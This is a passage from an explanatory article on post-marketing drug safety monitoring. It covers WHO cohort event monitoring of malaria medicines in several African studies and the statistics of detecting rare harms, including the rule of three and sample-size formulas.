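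In studies published from 2006 to 2016, the median follow-up was 15 months in New Zealand and six months in England. The median New Zealand cohort had 6,891 patients, about two-thirds the size of the English one. This suggests that the New Zealand cohorts had become smaller since Coulter's 2000 paper, although a few very large studies can raise a mean without affecting a median. England's larger cohorts were more likely to include an uncommon harm that appears within a few months, while New Zealand's longer follow-up was more likely to pick up a harm that appears after a year.

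### What patients thought about privacy

The programme kept patients' names, prescriptions and illnesses for many years. In *Privacy issues and the monitoring of sumatriptan*, Coulter (2001) examined how this fitted with New Zealand's Health Information Privacy Code and how patients responded. The programme had monitored 14,964 people taking sumatriptan, recorded 107,646 prescriptions for them (about seven each), and received 2,344 reports describing 3,987 adverse events.

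Unlike patients in the English studies, most of these patients helped to record the events, either in person or in a telephone interview. None of the New Zealand patients objected to the monitoring on privacy grounds. Coulter concluded that patients care more about the safety of medicines than about a slight risk to their confidentiality, as long as the programme takes reasonable precautions.

The absence of complaints is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Coulter was assessing his own programme, and a patient who feels uneasy may not complain to a doctor or an interviewer. Sumatriptan treats migraine, which few people are ashamed of having. Patients taking medicines for HIV or schizophrenia might have felt differently about a research centre storing their names. Still, nearly 15,000 people is a large group, and many of them had a chance to object when they spoke to someone about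 the monitoring. Coulter later repeated the conclusion as general advice in the WHO handbook, for countries whose patients and privacy laws were very different from New Zealand's.

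## How did WHO adapt the method for malaria medicines, and what did the African cohorts find?

In most countries with endemic malaria, researchers could not copy PEM because nobody had a list of the people who took malaria medicines or a complete record of what happened to them afterwards. Patients got their tablets from clinics, dispensaries and shops, usually without a prescription that passed through a central office. Dodoo, Fogg and colleagues report in *A cohort-event monitoring study to describe the profile of adverse events* that most outpatients in Ghana kept their own medical records on paper, if they had any, and moved between government clinics, private clinics and drug shops. A doctor in Accra who received a green form from the English unit might never have seen the patient again and would have had little to report.

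In WHO's version of the method, clinic staff enrolled patients on the day of treatment and questioned them, or their parents, a week later. Coulter wrote the instructions after training courses in Zambia and Ghana in 2007. African countries were then switching quickly to ACTs, which pair an artemisinin drug with a longer-lasting partner such as amodiaquine. Doctors knew least about the safety of the new medicines in young children and pregnant women, for whom malaria is most dangerous.

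### From treatment to the day-7 visit

Suppose a mother takes her feverish four-year-old son to a rural clinic where the national centre is monitoring an ACT. WHO calls such a clinic a sentinel site. The centre can enrol patients at every clinic in the malaria programme or at a selection that represents the whole country. WHO advises the centre to appoint a full-time coordinator and begin with a pilot study.

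The staff enrol every patient they treat with the medicine, whatever their age or other illnesses, until the cohort reaches its target size. They leave out anyone they did not see at the start of treatment.

The clinic uses two questionnaires. Before the boy sees the nurse, an assistant writes his name, address, age, sex and weight on form A. The nurse adds the brand and dose of the ACT, his other illnesses and any medicine he has taken in the past two weeks, including traditional remedies. She also asks about health problems in the previous seven days, such as an ear infection or measles, so that the centre can compare the weeks before and after treatment.

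The forms are self-copying, and the clinic sends the top copy of form A to the national centre without waiting for form B, so the centre knows that the boy has started treatment and can notice if his second form never arrives. If the clinic sent both forms together after the second visit, a child who died at home might never enter the records.

Seven days later the mother brings the boy back, ideally to the same nurse, who records on form B anything new or worse since treatment began. Clinics often check malaria patients after three to five days, but WHO considered this too early for safety monitoring because staff could miss a reaction that was still developing, such as liver damage. A mother whose son has recovered has little reason to return, so the handbook suggests paying her travel costs or giving the family a treated mosquito net.

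If she still does not come, a support worker visits the home within another seven days. The worker asks about the boy's health and sends him back to the clinic if he has a new problem or an old one has worsened.

The nurse describes events in her own words and does not judge their cause. As in New Zealand, a clinically trained reviewer at the national centre chooses a standard term for each event, checks how serious it was and assesses its relationship to the medicine. Coulter expected African centres to add many terms to the dictionary, because their patients would have different background illnesses, such as parasitic diseases and malnutrition.

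The nurse also reports that the boy's malaria test is still positive. He may have vomited the tablets or not taken them all, or the clinic may have received counterfeit or badly stored medicine. A cluster of failed treatments could therefore reveal a problem with the supply.

After the second visit, the system again depends largely on someone suspecting the medicine. If the boy becomes ill three weeks later and the nurse thinks the ACT is responsible, she fills in an ordinary voluntary report and stamps it "CEM" so that the centre can add it to his record. If nobody suspects the ACT, the centre will probably not hear about the illness.

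Pregnancy needs a much longer follow-up. At the time, WHO advised against artemisinin drugs in the first three months of pregnancy because it had too little information about their safety, but many women would take them before they knew they were pregnant. The handbook tells staff to contact every woman aged 14 to 50 again four or five months after treatment and ask whether she could have been pregnant when she was treated. It also suggests pregnancy tests at the day-7 visit, which would be more reliable and probably cheaper than home visits but would require ethical approval. Staff then follow each pregnant woman until the birth and record the baby's health.

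### Medicines that people take for months or years

WHO then extended the method to other diseases. Coulter's handbook on antiretrovirals, which treat HIV, first appeared in 2009, and one on tuberculosis medicines followed in 2012. An ACT course lasts three days, so staff can find most of its early effects in a single visit a week later. Tuberculosis treatment takes months and HIV treatment continues for life, so staff have to question the same patients repeatedly, which they can do when patients collect more medicine or have a check-up.

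Repeated visits can reveal harms that develop slowly, but the events are harder to interpret because these patients take several medicines together and both diseases cause many symptoms of their own. If a patient with HIV develops a rash in the fourth month, the reviewer has to consider each antiretroviral, any other medicine and HIV itself as possible causes.

### How researchers followed patients in practice

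Dodoo and colleagues in Accra, Ghana, began their study before WHO published its handbook. They planned to compare artesunate-amodiaquine, an ACT, with chlorproguanil-dapsone, which contains no artemisinin. WHO then recommended that countries treat uncomplicated malaria only with ACTs, and the sponsor, a tropical disease research programme based at WHO, ended the comparison. The researchers turned the project into a general study of patients taking any malaria medicine.

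Between April and November 2006, researchers enrolled 2,831 patients at the pharmacies of 24 hospitals and clinics, and later reached 2,092 of them. Research assistants telephoned most of these patients within a week and visited a few at home. The researchers also opened six telephone lines, asked patients to report "anything that worries you", and gave each a card for 28 days of free treatment at a designated clinic. Sixty patients went to that clinic with a suspected reaction.

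In a rural district of Senegal, by contrast, nurses at five small health facilities monitored patients as part of their normal work. *Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring in a rural district* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012) covers 3,708 patients who took artesunate-amodiaquine between 2001 and 2009. The nurses watched almost all of them swallow the tablets and questioned them several times over 28 days, using a checklist of ten symptoms.

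The researchers asked the nurses to enrol as many patients as they could manage, to see whether a busy clinic could sustain the work. In 2001 the nurses enrolled nearly every eligible patient. They enrolled a smaller proportion as they treated more people, and over the nine years they enrolled about a quarter of all patients who received the medicine.

Community health workers did most of the follow-up in the Agboville district of Côte d'Ivoire. Assi, Aba and colleagues trained 70 of them and gave them bicycles (*Safety of a fixed-dose combination of artesunate and amodiaquine*, 2017). The workers visited patients three to ten days after treatment, asked about new or worsening symptoms and counted any leftover tablets. Sanofi, which makes the tablet, set up the study with public research institutes and other organisations.

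The researchers had expected to spend two years at four health centres. Enrolment was slow and a civil war threatened the work, so they expanded to seven centres, and the study ran from February 2010 to October 2013. They enrolled 12,198 patients, some of whom had malaria more than once, and assessed 15,161 of 15,228 treatments. Follow-up was nearly complete partly because staff did not enrol people they would not be able to follow.

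A study in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Mozambique and Tanzania reached a similar size in only ten months. In *Prospective observational study to evaluate the clinical safety*, Baiden, Oduro and colleagues (2015) report treating 10,925 patients with the ACT dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine, starting in September 2013, in seven areas where researchers already tracked the population. They contacted patients at home or by telephone around day 5 and again on day 28, and lost touch with fewer than 1%. The European Medicines Agency had requested the study after approving the medicine in 2011, because trials had shown a change in the heart's electrical activity.

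Nigeria's cohort included patients from 18 health facilities across the country who took one of two ACTs. Bassi, Osakwe and colleagues followed them up on days 3 and 7 (*Cohort event monitoring of patients treated for uncomplicated malaria*, 2016). *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* lists 10,259 patients for the Nigerian programme and 8,040 for a Tanzanian cohort taking artemether-lumefantrine.

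All of these studies followed patients who could take tablets. In *Safety Experience During Real-World Use of Injectable Artesunate in Public Health Facilities* (2018), Ampadu, Dodoo and colleagues adapted the method for hospital patients who received injections for severe malaria. In 2016 they followed 1,103 patients at eight hospitals in Ghana and Uganda, contacting them weekly for four weeks, mostly by telephone.

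Researchers in several of the studies did not follow WHO's advice to enrol everyone. Those in Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and the four-country study excluded women they knew to be pregnant, and those in Senegal and the four-country study also excluded breastfeeding women. These exclusions protected patients from a medicine of uncertain safety, but they also meant the studies could add little to what WHO most wanted to know about pregnancy.

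### Why did 5% of patients have events in one study and 29% in another?

| Study | Number followed | Age | Contact after treatment | Share with at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoo and colleagues, Accra | 2,092 patients | About two-thirds over 12 | Mostly one telephone call within 7 days | 29% |
| Brasseur and colleagues, Senegal | 3,708 patients | Mean 16 | Clinic visits up to day 28 | 12% |
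| Assi and colleagues, Côte d'Ivoire | 15,161 treatments | Median 3 | One home visit, planned for days 3 to 10 | 13% of treatments |
| Baiden and colleagues, four countries | 10,925 patients | About half under 6 | Visit or call around day 5 and on day 28 | 5% |
| Ampadu and colleagues, Ghana and Uganda | 1,103 patients | Median 4 | Weekly calls or visits up to day 28 | 18% |

These figures do not show that dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine is safer than artesunate-amodiaquine, because the researchers collected and counted events in different ways.

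How staff question patients can change how many adverse events are recorded for the same medicine. *Safety and efficacy of pyronaridine–artesunate paediatric granules* (2024) reports adverse events in 64% of 667 patients who took this ACT in clinical trials, but in only 18% of 2,599 children in a cohort study of ordinary use. In trials of malaria medicines, staff typically see patients every day at first and ask about symptoms each time, so they hear about more symptoms than a health worker who asks once, several days later.

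Timing also mattered in Côte d'Ivoire, where health workers recorded more events when they visited sooner after treatment. Patients visited later may have forgotten mild symptoms. But Assi and colleagues suspected that some of the earliest visits happened because patients had already fallen ill and called the health worker.

Even one visit uncovers far more events than voluntary reporting. Assi and colleagues cite a study in Senegal in which patients taking similar medicines voluntarily reported about ten events per 100,000 treatments. The Ivorian health workers recorded the equivalent of about 17,000 per 100,000.

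A longer follow-up also records more events. In the injectable artesunate study, half of the patients who had an event had their first one more than nine days after treatment. If Ampadu and colleagues had stopped after a week, they would have found events in about 7% of patients instead of 18%. But events that begin in the third or fourth week are more likely to be caused by something other than the medicine, such as a new infection.

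Age may explain some of the difference between Accra and Côte d'Ivoire, because most patients in Côte d'Ivoire were small children. In Senegal, children under six made up 17% of the patients of known age but only 8% of those with an event. Young children may have tolerated the medicine better, but toddlers also cannot tell a nurse that they feel dizzy or sick. In Accra, the odds of reporting an event were about 1.6 times as high for patients over 12 as for children under five.

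Age cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Accra, parents reported weakness in 14% of children under five who took artesunate-amodiaquine, while health workers in Côte d'Ivoire recorded it after 4.5% of treatments with the same combination.

Malaria symptoms probably account for much of what remains. Weakness, headache, vomiting and fever can come from the disease and may last for several days after treatment starts. The nurses in Senegal recorded symptoms before treatment, so Brasseur and colleagues could separate old symptoms from new ones. Of the 441 patients who had at least one symptom after treatment, 94 had symptoms that were just as bad before it. Excluding these patients lowers the proportion with an event from 12% to 9%.

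The researchers in Accra did not record symptoms before treatment. Some of their 29% must therefore be patients who still had malaria symptoms or had another illness, since about 90% of prescriptions followed a diagnosis made without a test for the parasite. However, some adults told the research assistants that the weakness they felt after taking the tablets was quite different from the weakness of malaria. Newspapers and broadcasters had reported side effects of artesunate-amodiaquine around that time, which may have made patients more likely to notice or mention them.

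Recording symptoms before treatment helps only if staff do it consistently. The nurses in Senegal recorded them for fewer than 2% of patients in 2003, when they enrolled the most people, but for more than 90% in 2001 and from 2007 to 2009. All these patients had malaria and fever, so it is very unlikely that almost everyone in 2003 had no other symptoms. If a busy nurse does not write down a headache before treatment, the same headache will look like a new event a few days later. The nurses also recorded fewer new events in busy years, so poor recording could make the count of new events either too high or too low.

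Results can vary widely even when every site uses the same medicine and protocol. In the four-country study, sites recorded from 46 to 134 events per 1,000 patients. Patients at the site with the highest rate may have been less healthy, or the staff there may have asked better questions, but it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone.

Finally, researchers sometimes count events and sometimes count the patients who had them. Baiden and colleagues give a rate of 7.3% in their discussion, dividing 797 events by 10,925 patients. But some patients had more than one event, and only 566 patients, or 5.2%, had any.

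### Serious events and deaths

Serious events were uncommon among patients with uncomplicated malaria. Staff recorded 19 in Senegal, about five per 1,000 patients, and 32 in the four-country study, about three per 1,000. In Côte d'Ivoire, 100 of the 15,161 treatments led to a serious event, or nearly seven per 1,000. In Senegal, most of the serious cases were patients who vomited repeatedly or became very weak and had to go to hospital for a different treatment. All of them recovered.

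A pharmacovigilance committee judged that the medicine caused none of the 22 deaths in Côte d'Ivoire. Most of these patients had died of malaria or anaemia. Reviewers also thought that the medicine was unrelated, or unlikely to be related, to the six deaths in the four-country study. They had limited evidence for some of these judgements, because two of the children died at home and the researchers had to rely on verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks the family about the final illness.

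The only patient who died in Accra was a 35-year-old man who had been treated for malaria. A post-mortem examination showed that he died of complications of typhoid fever. Without the examination, reviewers might have attributed his death to malaria or the medicine.

Patients who needed injections were much sicker. Seventeen had serious events, and 13 of these patients died. The reviewers classified two deaths, both of toddlers with severe anaemia, as possibly related to artesunate. They could not assess four others, because the patients had left hospital seriously ill and died elsewhere, and their families did not want to give more information.

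The death rate of 1.2% was still surprisingly low for severe malaria. In a large African trial of the same medicine, 8.5% of patients died. Ampadu and colleagues suggest that many of their patients did not have severe malaria, since the hospitals did not apply a strict definition. Most of the patients had also started treatment before joining the study, so anyone who died before enrolment would not have been counted.

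### Which findings were new?

The clearest new finding concerned artesunate-amodiaquine and extrapyramidal reactions, which are disturbances in how the brain controls movement. A patient may shake, or the tongue may stick out involuntarily. Sanofi already knew of a few poorly described cases when it planned the study in Côte d'Ivoire, so the health workers were trained to recognise the symptoms.

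They found three cases, and all three patients recovered after an injection of diazepam. The evidence against the medicine was far from conclusive, because each patient had also taken a herbal remedy, and one later took artesunate-amodiaquine again by accident without any such reaction. Sanofi reviewed the evidence in 2012 and nevertheless added extrapyramidal reactions to the official prescribing information.

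Other cohorts had similar cases. Two children in Senegal went to hospital after their tongues stuck out involuntarily within hours of the second dose, and Dodoo and colleagues found three possible cases in Accra, two of tremor and one of tongue protrusion. But much of the evidence came from voluntary reports. Researchers identified 49 cases in WHO's worldwide database, and Dodoo and colleagues describe the resulting signal as the first published from Africa to rely entirely on African voluntary reports.

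Because the Ivorian cohort recorded the number of treatments as well as the number of cases, it is possible to calculate a rate. Three cases in about 15,000 treatments is one in 5,000, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly one in 25,000 and one in 1,700.

The nurses in Senegal found a problem with packaging and dosing that a clinical trial would probably have missed, because trial staff usually measure doses carefully. Between 2003 and 2009, many patients received artesunate and amodiaquine as separate tablets in one blister pack, with the dose based on age instead of weight. Nearly half of the patients whose dose the researchers could check took too much amodiaquine. Patients who took too much had more than twice the odds of a new or worse symptom, although this difference was statistically significant only for 2003 to 2007. By 2012, Senegal used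 only a tablet that combined both drugs.

Researchers could also use the Nigerian cohort to study patients whom trials often exclude. In *Impact of comorbidity on adverse drug reaction profile*, Bassi, Osakwe and colleagues (2017) compared about 1,000 patients who had another condition, most often high blood pressure, with about 1,000 who did not. They recorded suspected reactions in 19.6% of the patients with another condition and 7.6% of those without.

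This difference is hard to interpret because the patients with other conditions were on average 14 years older, and illnesses such as HIV and osteoarthritis cause weakness and pain with or without malaria tablets. After adjustment for age and several other factors, these patients still had 2.3 times the odds of a suspected reaction. But the paper uses "adverse reaction" and "adverse event" almost interchangeably, so some of the excess may come from the other illnesses or the medicines for them.

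In the four-country study, Baiden and colleagues investigated a heart risk that doctors already suspected. They recorded the heart's electrical activity in 1,002 patients before, during and after treatment to measure the QT interval, the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to contract and reset with each beat. If the interval becomes too long, the heart can develop a dangerous rhythm. A few hours after the third dose, it was on average 23 milliseconds longer than before treatment, and by day 7 it was almost back to normal. The interval exceeded the study's danger level of 500 milliseconds in three patients after that dose and in two others on day 7.

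None of the five had symptoms, so a nurse who only asked how they felt would have found nothing. Malaria itself can also lengthen the interval, so it is uncertain how much of the change the medicine caused.

Apart from these findings, the cohorts mainly confirmed what doctors already knew. The most common suspected reactions in Côte d'Ivoire were weakness, sleepiness, vomiting and dizziness, all already on the label. Nearly all the events in Accra were also listed for the medicines concerned, and the researchers in Tanzania found no major safety problem. These results were useful to health ministries giving ACTs to millions of people, although cohorts of this size could not rule out very rare harms.

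The cohorts also could not rule out harms that show up only in blood tests. Amodiaquine can damage the liver and lower the white blood cell count. The health workers in Côte d'Ivoire saw no patients with symptoms of either, but nobody tested blood routinely, and a mild case might have caused no symptoms.

The lack of tests was a greater problem for injectable artesunate. Doctors had already reported that some patients' red blood cells broke down about two weeks after treatment, which can cause severe anaemia. To check for this, researchers need to measure haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, at the start and around day 14. Ampadu and colleagues wanted to observe normal care, so they did not order tests. Only eight of the 1,103 patients had a haemoglobin measurement on day 14. The two toddlers who died with severe anaemia may have had this reaction, but nobody could tell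 without earlier measurements.

WHO's partners have since also used cohort event monitoring for vaccines, including one against Japanese encephalitis in Sri Lanka. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (2026) describes the method's role in the introduction of the first malaria vaccine. According to the paper, researchers used selected hospitals and a count of deaths in the community to investigate possible harms seen in the main trial. They designed the cohorts to look for certain rare conditions chosen in advance, and relied on improved national safety reporting to find unexpected rare harms.

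## How many users must be followed to detect a rare harm?

A cohort of 10,000 patients will probably include at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 3,000. But one case is seldom enough for anyone to recognise the harm, and reliably seeing at least three requires nearly 19,000 patients. If the harm is something that often happens anyway, such as a headache, even 19,000 may be far too few.

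### The chance of including one case

Suppose a new medicine causes liver failure in one user out of 3,000. Each user then has a 2,999 in 3,000 chance of avoiding it. The chance that all 10,000 people in a cohort avoid it is that fraction raised to the power of 10,000, which is about 3.6%. So there is about a 96% chance that at least one person in the cohort has liver failure.

For any number of users, n, and any risk, p, the formula is:

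chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When the risk is small, 1 − p is almost the same as e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the formula becomes 1 − e^(−np). The chance of seeing at least one case then depends only on np, the number of cases researchers should expect on average, which is 3.3 here. That chance is 63% if they expect one case and 95% if they expect three.

WHO's malaria handbook has a table of these chances to help centres choose the size of a cohort. This is a selection from it:

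| Patients followed | Harm affects 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 18% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 45% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 99% | 86% | 63% |
| 15,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 78% |

The top row matters even for a large study, because some groups of patients within it may be small. If 200 of the 10,000 patients are pregnant, the cohort has only an 18% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one pregnant woman in 1,000. WHO therefore suggests that centres enrol patients for longer if they are particularly interested in a small group.

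### What it means to see no cases

Researchers often finish following a group of users in which nobody had liver failure, and want to know how large the risk could still be. A common answer is the largest risk, p, that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no cases among n users. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the highest plausible risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

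In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that none of their patients had died or had complications after keyhole surgery. They credited the formula to the statistician Hanley and advised using it for groups of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 60 successful operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above 5%.

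By the same rule, the trials before approval can exclude only relatively high risks. If none of 1,700 trial patients had liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as one in 570. The typical cohorts in *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* can exclude smaller risks. With no cases, the median English PEM study could rule out a risk above about one in 3,500, the median New Zealand study one in 2,300, and the median CEM study one in 1,600.

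These figures are upper limits, which are easy to misuse as estimates. Suppose that none of 10,000 patients had liver failure or kidney failure. The upper limit is 3 in 10,000 for each condition, and it is also 3 in 10,000 for having at least one of them, because no patient had either. Adding the two separate limits would give 6 in 10,000, which is twice the correct figure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because it becomes more pessimistic when people combine risks, which can mislead someone choosing between treatments.

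### Why three cases need a much larger cohort

According to the handbook, a centre usually needs at least three events for a meaningful assessment, although a single serious one can matter. This fits Coulter's rule that three "probable" cases can make a signal if there is no "certain" one. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA (2025), sets similar minimum numbers when it searches voluntary reports by computer. For most medicines, it requires five reports of an event, or three in which the medicine is the only suspected cause. The event's share of that medicine's reports must also be at least three times its share of other medicines' reports. For products under extra scrutiny, two reports and a ratio of two are enough.

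If m is the expected number of cases, the chance of seeing at least three is:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The three terms in the brackets account for seeing no cases, one case and two cases. For a harm that affects one user in 3,000, a cohort of 10,000 has a 96% chance of including at least one case, but only about a 65% chance of including at least three. To have a 95% chance of at least three, the centre must follow about 18,900 patients. The target of 10,000 is a compromise between cost and sensitivity. A cohort of that size works well for a harm that affects one user in 1,000, but has an 8% chance of including at least three cases of a harm that affects one in 10,000.

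These calculations count only patients whose outcomes the centre learns. If a centre identifies 10,000 users but doctors return forms for only half of them, the chance of learning about at least one case falls from 96% to 81%, and the chance of learning about at least three falls from 65% to 23%. The English unit avoided most of this loss by sending out about 20,000 forms. Even then, the calculation holds only if patients with the harm are as likely as other patients to have their forms returned.

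Poor information about the cases has the same effect. If 10,000 forms come back but only half of the true cases have enough detail for a reviewer to classify them as "probable", the chance of finding at least three such cases is again 23%.

### Events that happen anyway

All of this assumes that somebody will recognise the event as unusual. Onakpoya (2017) points out in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that the rule of three applies when the event does not normally occur without the medicine. Applied Clinical Trials, a magazine for people who run drug studies, gives two examples that nearly meet this condition: agranulocytosis, in which a patient loses most of an important type of white blood cell, and toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Both are so rare that a single report is a warning. For more common illnesses, one to three cases may be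 coincidence.

The rule of three is little help when some patients would have the same problem without taking the medicine. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. The researchers expected to enrol 1,250 patients within two years. If none of them had a liver problem, the rule would put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size even without the drug, so the chance of seeing none was roughly one in nine million. They added a control group of similar size to learn whether patients on methoxyflurane had more liver problems than other patients.

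When an event has a background rate, researchers need to know whether the medicine has raised it. Suppose that they compare two groups of equal size, and that the event affects a proportion p₀ of people without the medicine and p₁ of people with it. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The researchers divide by the square of the difference they want to detect, so halving that difference requires about four times as many people.

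The table below applies this formula to a medicine that harms one extra user in 1,000, at different background rates. The first row uses the rule of three instead, because there is no background rate to compare with.

| Rate without the medicine | Rate with the medicine | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 for a 95% chance of one case |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 in each group |
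| 10 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 | About 163,000 in each group |
| 100 in 1,000 | 101 in 1,000 | About 1.4 million in each group |

The medicine harms the same number of people in every row. A centre could notice the harm in a modest cohort if it were an unusual skin disease, but would have no realistic chance if it were a slight increase in headaches. WHO gives diarrhoea as an example of an event that requires larger cohorts for this reason.

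The handbook's figures are slightly higher because they include a correction for small counts. To detect an increase from a rate of one in 1,000, a centre needs 25,476 patients in each group if the rate doubles, 8,805 if it triples and 4,993 if it quadruples. A cohort of 10,000 was therefore large enough to reveal the problem with the imaginary blood-pressure tablet, whose users had forty fractures in the first month and about ten in each later month. If there had been twenty fractures in the first month and ten in the second, chance could easily have explained the difference. Even if the true rate were the same in both months, thirty fractures would be split at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

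Event monitoring makes false alarms more likely because researchers look at many kinds of event. If the English unit tested each of the 1,197 low-level terms in its dictionary with a 5% chance of error, it could get about sixty false alarms from a harmless medicine. A stricter test reduces that number but requires more patients. With a 1% chance of error, detecting the same doubling takes 36,961 patients in each group.

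### Harms that appear after the study ends

In all these formulas, p is the chance that the event happens while researchers are following the patient. Suppose a medicine gives one user in 100 a cancer that takes at least two years to appear. A study that followed a million users for six months would find no cases caused by the medicine. The rule of three would correctly put the risk in those six months below 3 in a million, but researchers could not use that result to estimate the risk in later years.

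More often, a short study misses some of the cases. For example, a liver injury might eventually affect one user in 1,000 but begin within six months in only a tenth of those affected. Researchers who follow 10,000 users until every case has appeared can expect ten cases. If they stop after six months, they can expect one, and they have an 8% chance of seeing at least three.

A study can accumulate many person-years without following anyone long enough to detect a delayed harm. Following 10,000 people for six months gives 5,000 person-years, and so does following 1,000 people for five years, but only the five-year study could detect a harm that takes three years to develop.

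The median follow-up in CEM studies published from 2006 to 2016 was 0.7 months (about three weeks). This length suits a three-day course of malaria tablets better than a medicine taken for life. Even for malaria tablets, WHO acknowledges that its one-week visit may be too early to detect some important reactions. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* concludes that such studies cannot detect long-term harms such as cancer.

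### Are voluntary reports better for very rare harms?

Some researchers in that review argue that following a cohort is an inefficient way to find rare harms. They would use spontaneous reports to raise a suspicion, then run a separate study to confirm it. Voluntary reports can come from any user. According to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, larger numbers, broader coverage and longer follow-up help surveillance after approval find rare harms that early trials missed.

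WHO's handbook estimates that people in developed countries report less than 5% of reactions. If they report exactly 5%, the reports from 200,000 users will include about as many cases as a cohort of 10,000 in which every case is recorded, however rare the harm is. Once two million people have taken the medicine, the reports will include about ten times as many cases as the cohort.

But the 5% is an average, and doctors report dramatic harms far more often than falls. Reporting of all kinds of harm can also be much lower than 5%. A reaction to one in every 5,000 ACT treatments would have occurred about 48,000 times between 2004 and 2008, yet WHO's worldwide database had only 60 reports of any reaction to ACTs.

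A cohort can also have more cases early on, before 200,000 people have taken the medicine, although the English unit lost some of this advantage by waiting at least six months to send its forms. In *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a study of cancer drugs at a Chinese hospital, active follow-up found 160 reactions, while voluntary reporting found 50 over the same period. Active follow-up also found reactions 6.5 days earlier on average. Most of the difference in counts came from mild reactions, though. Active follow-up found 20 severe reactions and voluntary reporting found 15, so the study is weak evidence that active follow-up finds many more severe harms.

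For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, even an unusually large cohort is too small. The DSRU's study of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine aimed to enrol at least 10,000 people and observe each for at least 18 months, according to the Health Research Authority's *Active monitoring of the Safety of a COVID-19 Vaccine Study [COVID-19]*. *Safety and utilisation of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine* (Evans, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study enrolled 17,945. A cohort of that size would have only a 16% chance of including at least one case of such a harm. For a 95% chance of at least three cases, the study would have needed about 630,000 people.

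Researchers can reach such numbers by using existing medical records. Andrews (2022), in *Risk of venous thrombotic events*, used records of more than 45 million people in England, over 27 million of whom had received at least one dose of the AstraZeneca or Pfizer vaccine. The study found a link between a first AstraZeneca dose and blood clots in the veins of the brain in people aged 15 to 64. According to Health Data Research UK, William Whiteley, who led a similar project, said its very large size made its results on rare clots precise. But Andrews analysed hospital admissions for clots and low platelet counts, so someone had to suspect those harms before using the records to check for them.

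## How can a harm be traced to the product without an unexposed group?

Without an unexposed group (similar people who did not take the medicine), researchers can compare a medicine's users with themselves at another time, or with the users of another medicine. Either comparison can mislead if something besides the medicine differs between the two periods or groups. The New Zealand reviewers' method of judging cases one by one is little help with headaches or heart attacks, which many people would have had without the medicine.

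### The first month against the next five

The English unit compared the first month of treatment with months two to six. Suppose that 10,000 people start an invented medicine. Doctors record a first headache in 60 of them during the first month and in another 120 during the next five. Some patients stop taking the medicine along the way, so the first month contains 9,500 patient-months of treatment and the next five contain 40,000. The rates are:

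- month 1: 60 ÷ 9,500 = 6.3 per 1,000 patient-months
- months 2 to 6: 120 ÷ 40,000 = 3.0 per 1,000 patient-months

The difference is 3.3 per 1,000. Its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(60 ÷ 9,500² + 120 ÷ 40,000²) = 0.00086, or 0.86 per 1,000

The 99% interval for the difference extends 2.58 standard errors on each side, from about 1.1 to 5.5. It does not include zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 99% interval is stricter than the usual 95%, which reduces false alarms when researchers test hundreds of kinds of event. If these people would have had headaches at the later months' rate without the medicine, then the medicine caused about half of the 60 headaches in the first month.

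But the patients were still taking the medicine in the later months. If it caused headaches at a steady rate, the rate would be 6.3 per 1,000 in both periods and the difference would be zero. A harm that builds up slowly would make the difference negative.

Comparing the first month of use with the next five could have missed the harm from rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In one trial against placebo, the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. A later analysis, summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, disputed this delay and found more heart attacks in short trials too. But the comparison would also miss a risk that rose early and then stayed high.

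The comparison can also make symptoms of the treated illness look like effects of the medicine. People usually start a painkiller or an antibiotic when they feel worst, and many of their symptoms would fade over the next few months with or without treatment. Doctors often see patients again soon after starting them on something new, so they have more chances to record complaints in the first month. Patients who feel ill on the medicine also tend to stop taking it, so the data from later months come mostly from people who tolerate it well.

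### Reasons for stopping, and the cough on losartan

A patient who stops a medicine because of dizziness has made a rough judgement that the medicine caused it. Researchers can therefore rank events by how many patients stopped treatment because of them. Colds may be common in a cohort, but if hardly anyone stops the medicine because of a cold, researchers have little reason to suspect that the medicine causes colds.

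This clue depends on somebody suspecting the medicine, so it shares the weakness of voluntary reporting. The imaginary woman who broke her leg would probably have kept taking her blood-pressure tablets. Patients also stop medicines because they have recovered or the treatment is not working, so researchers need to know why a patient stopped as well as when.

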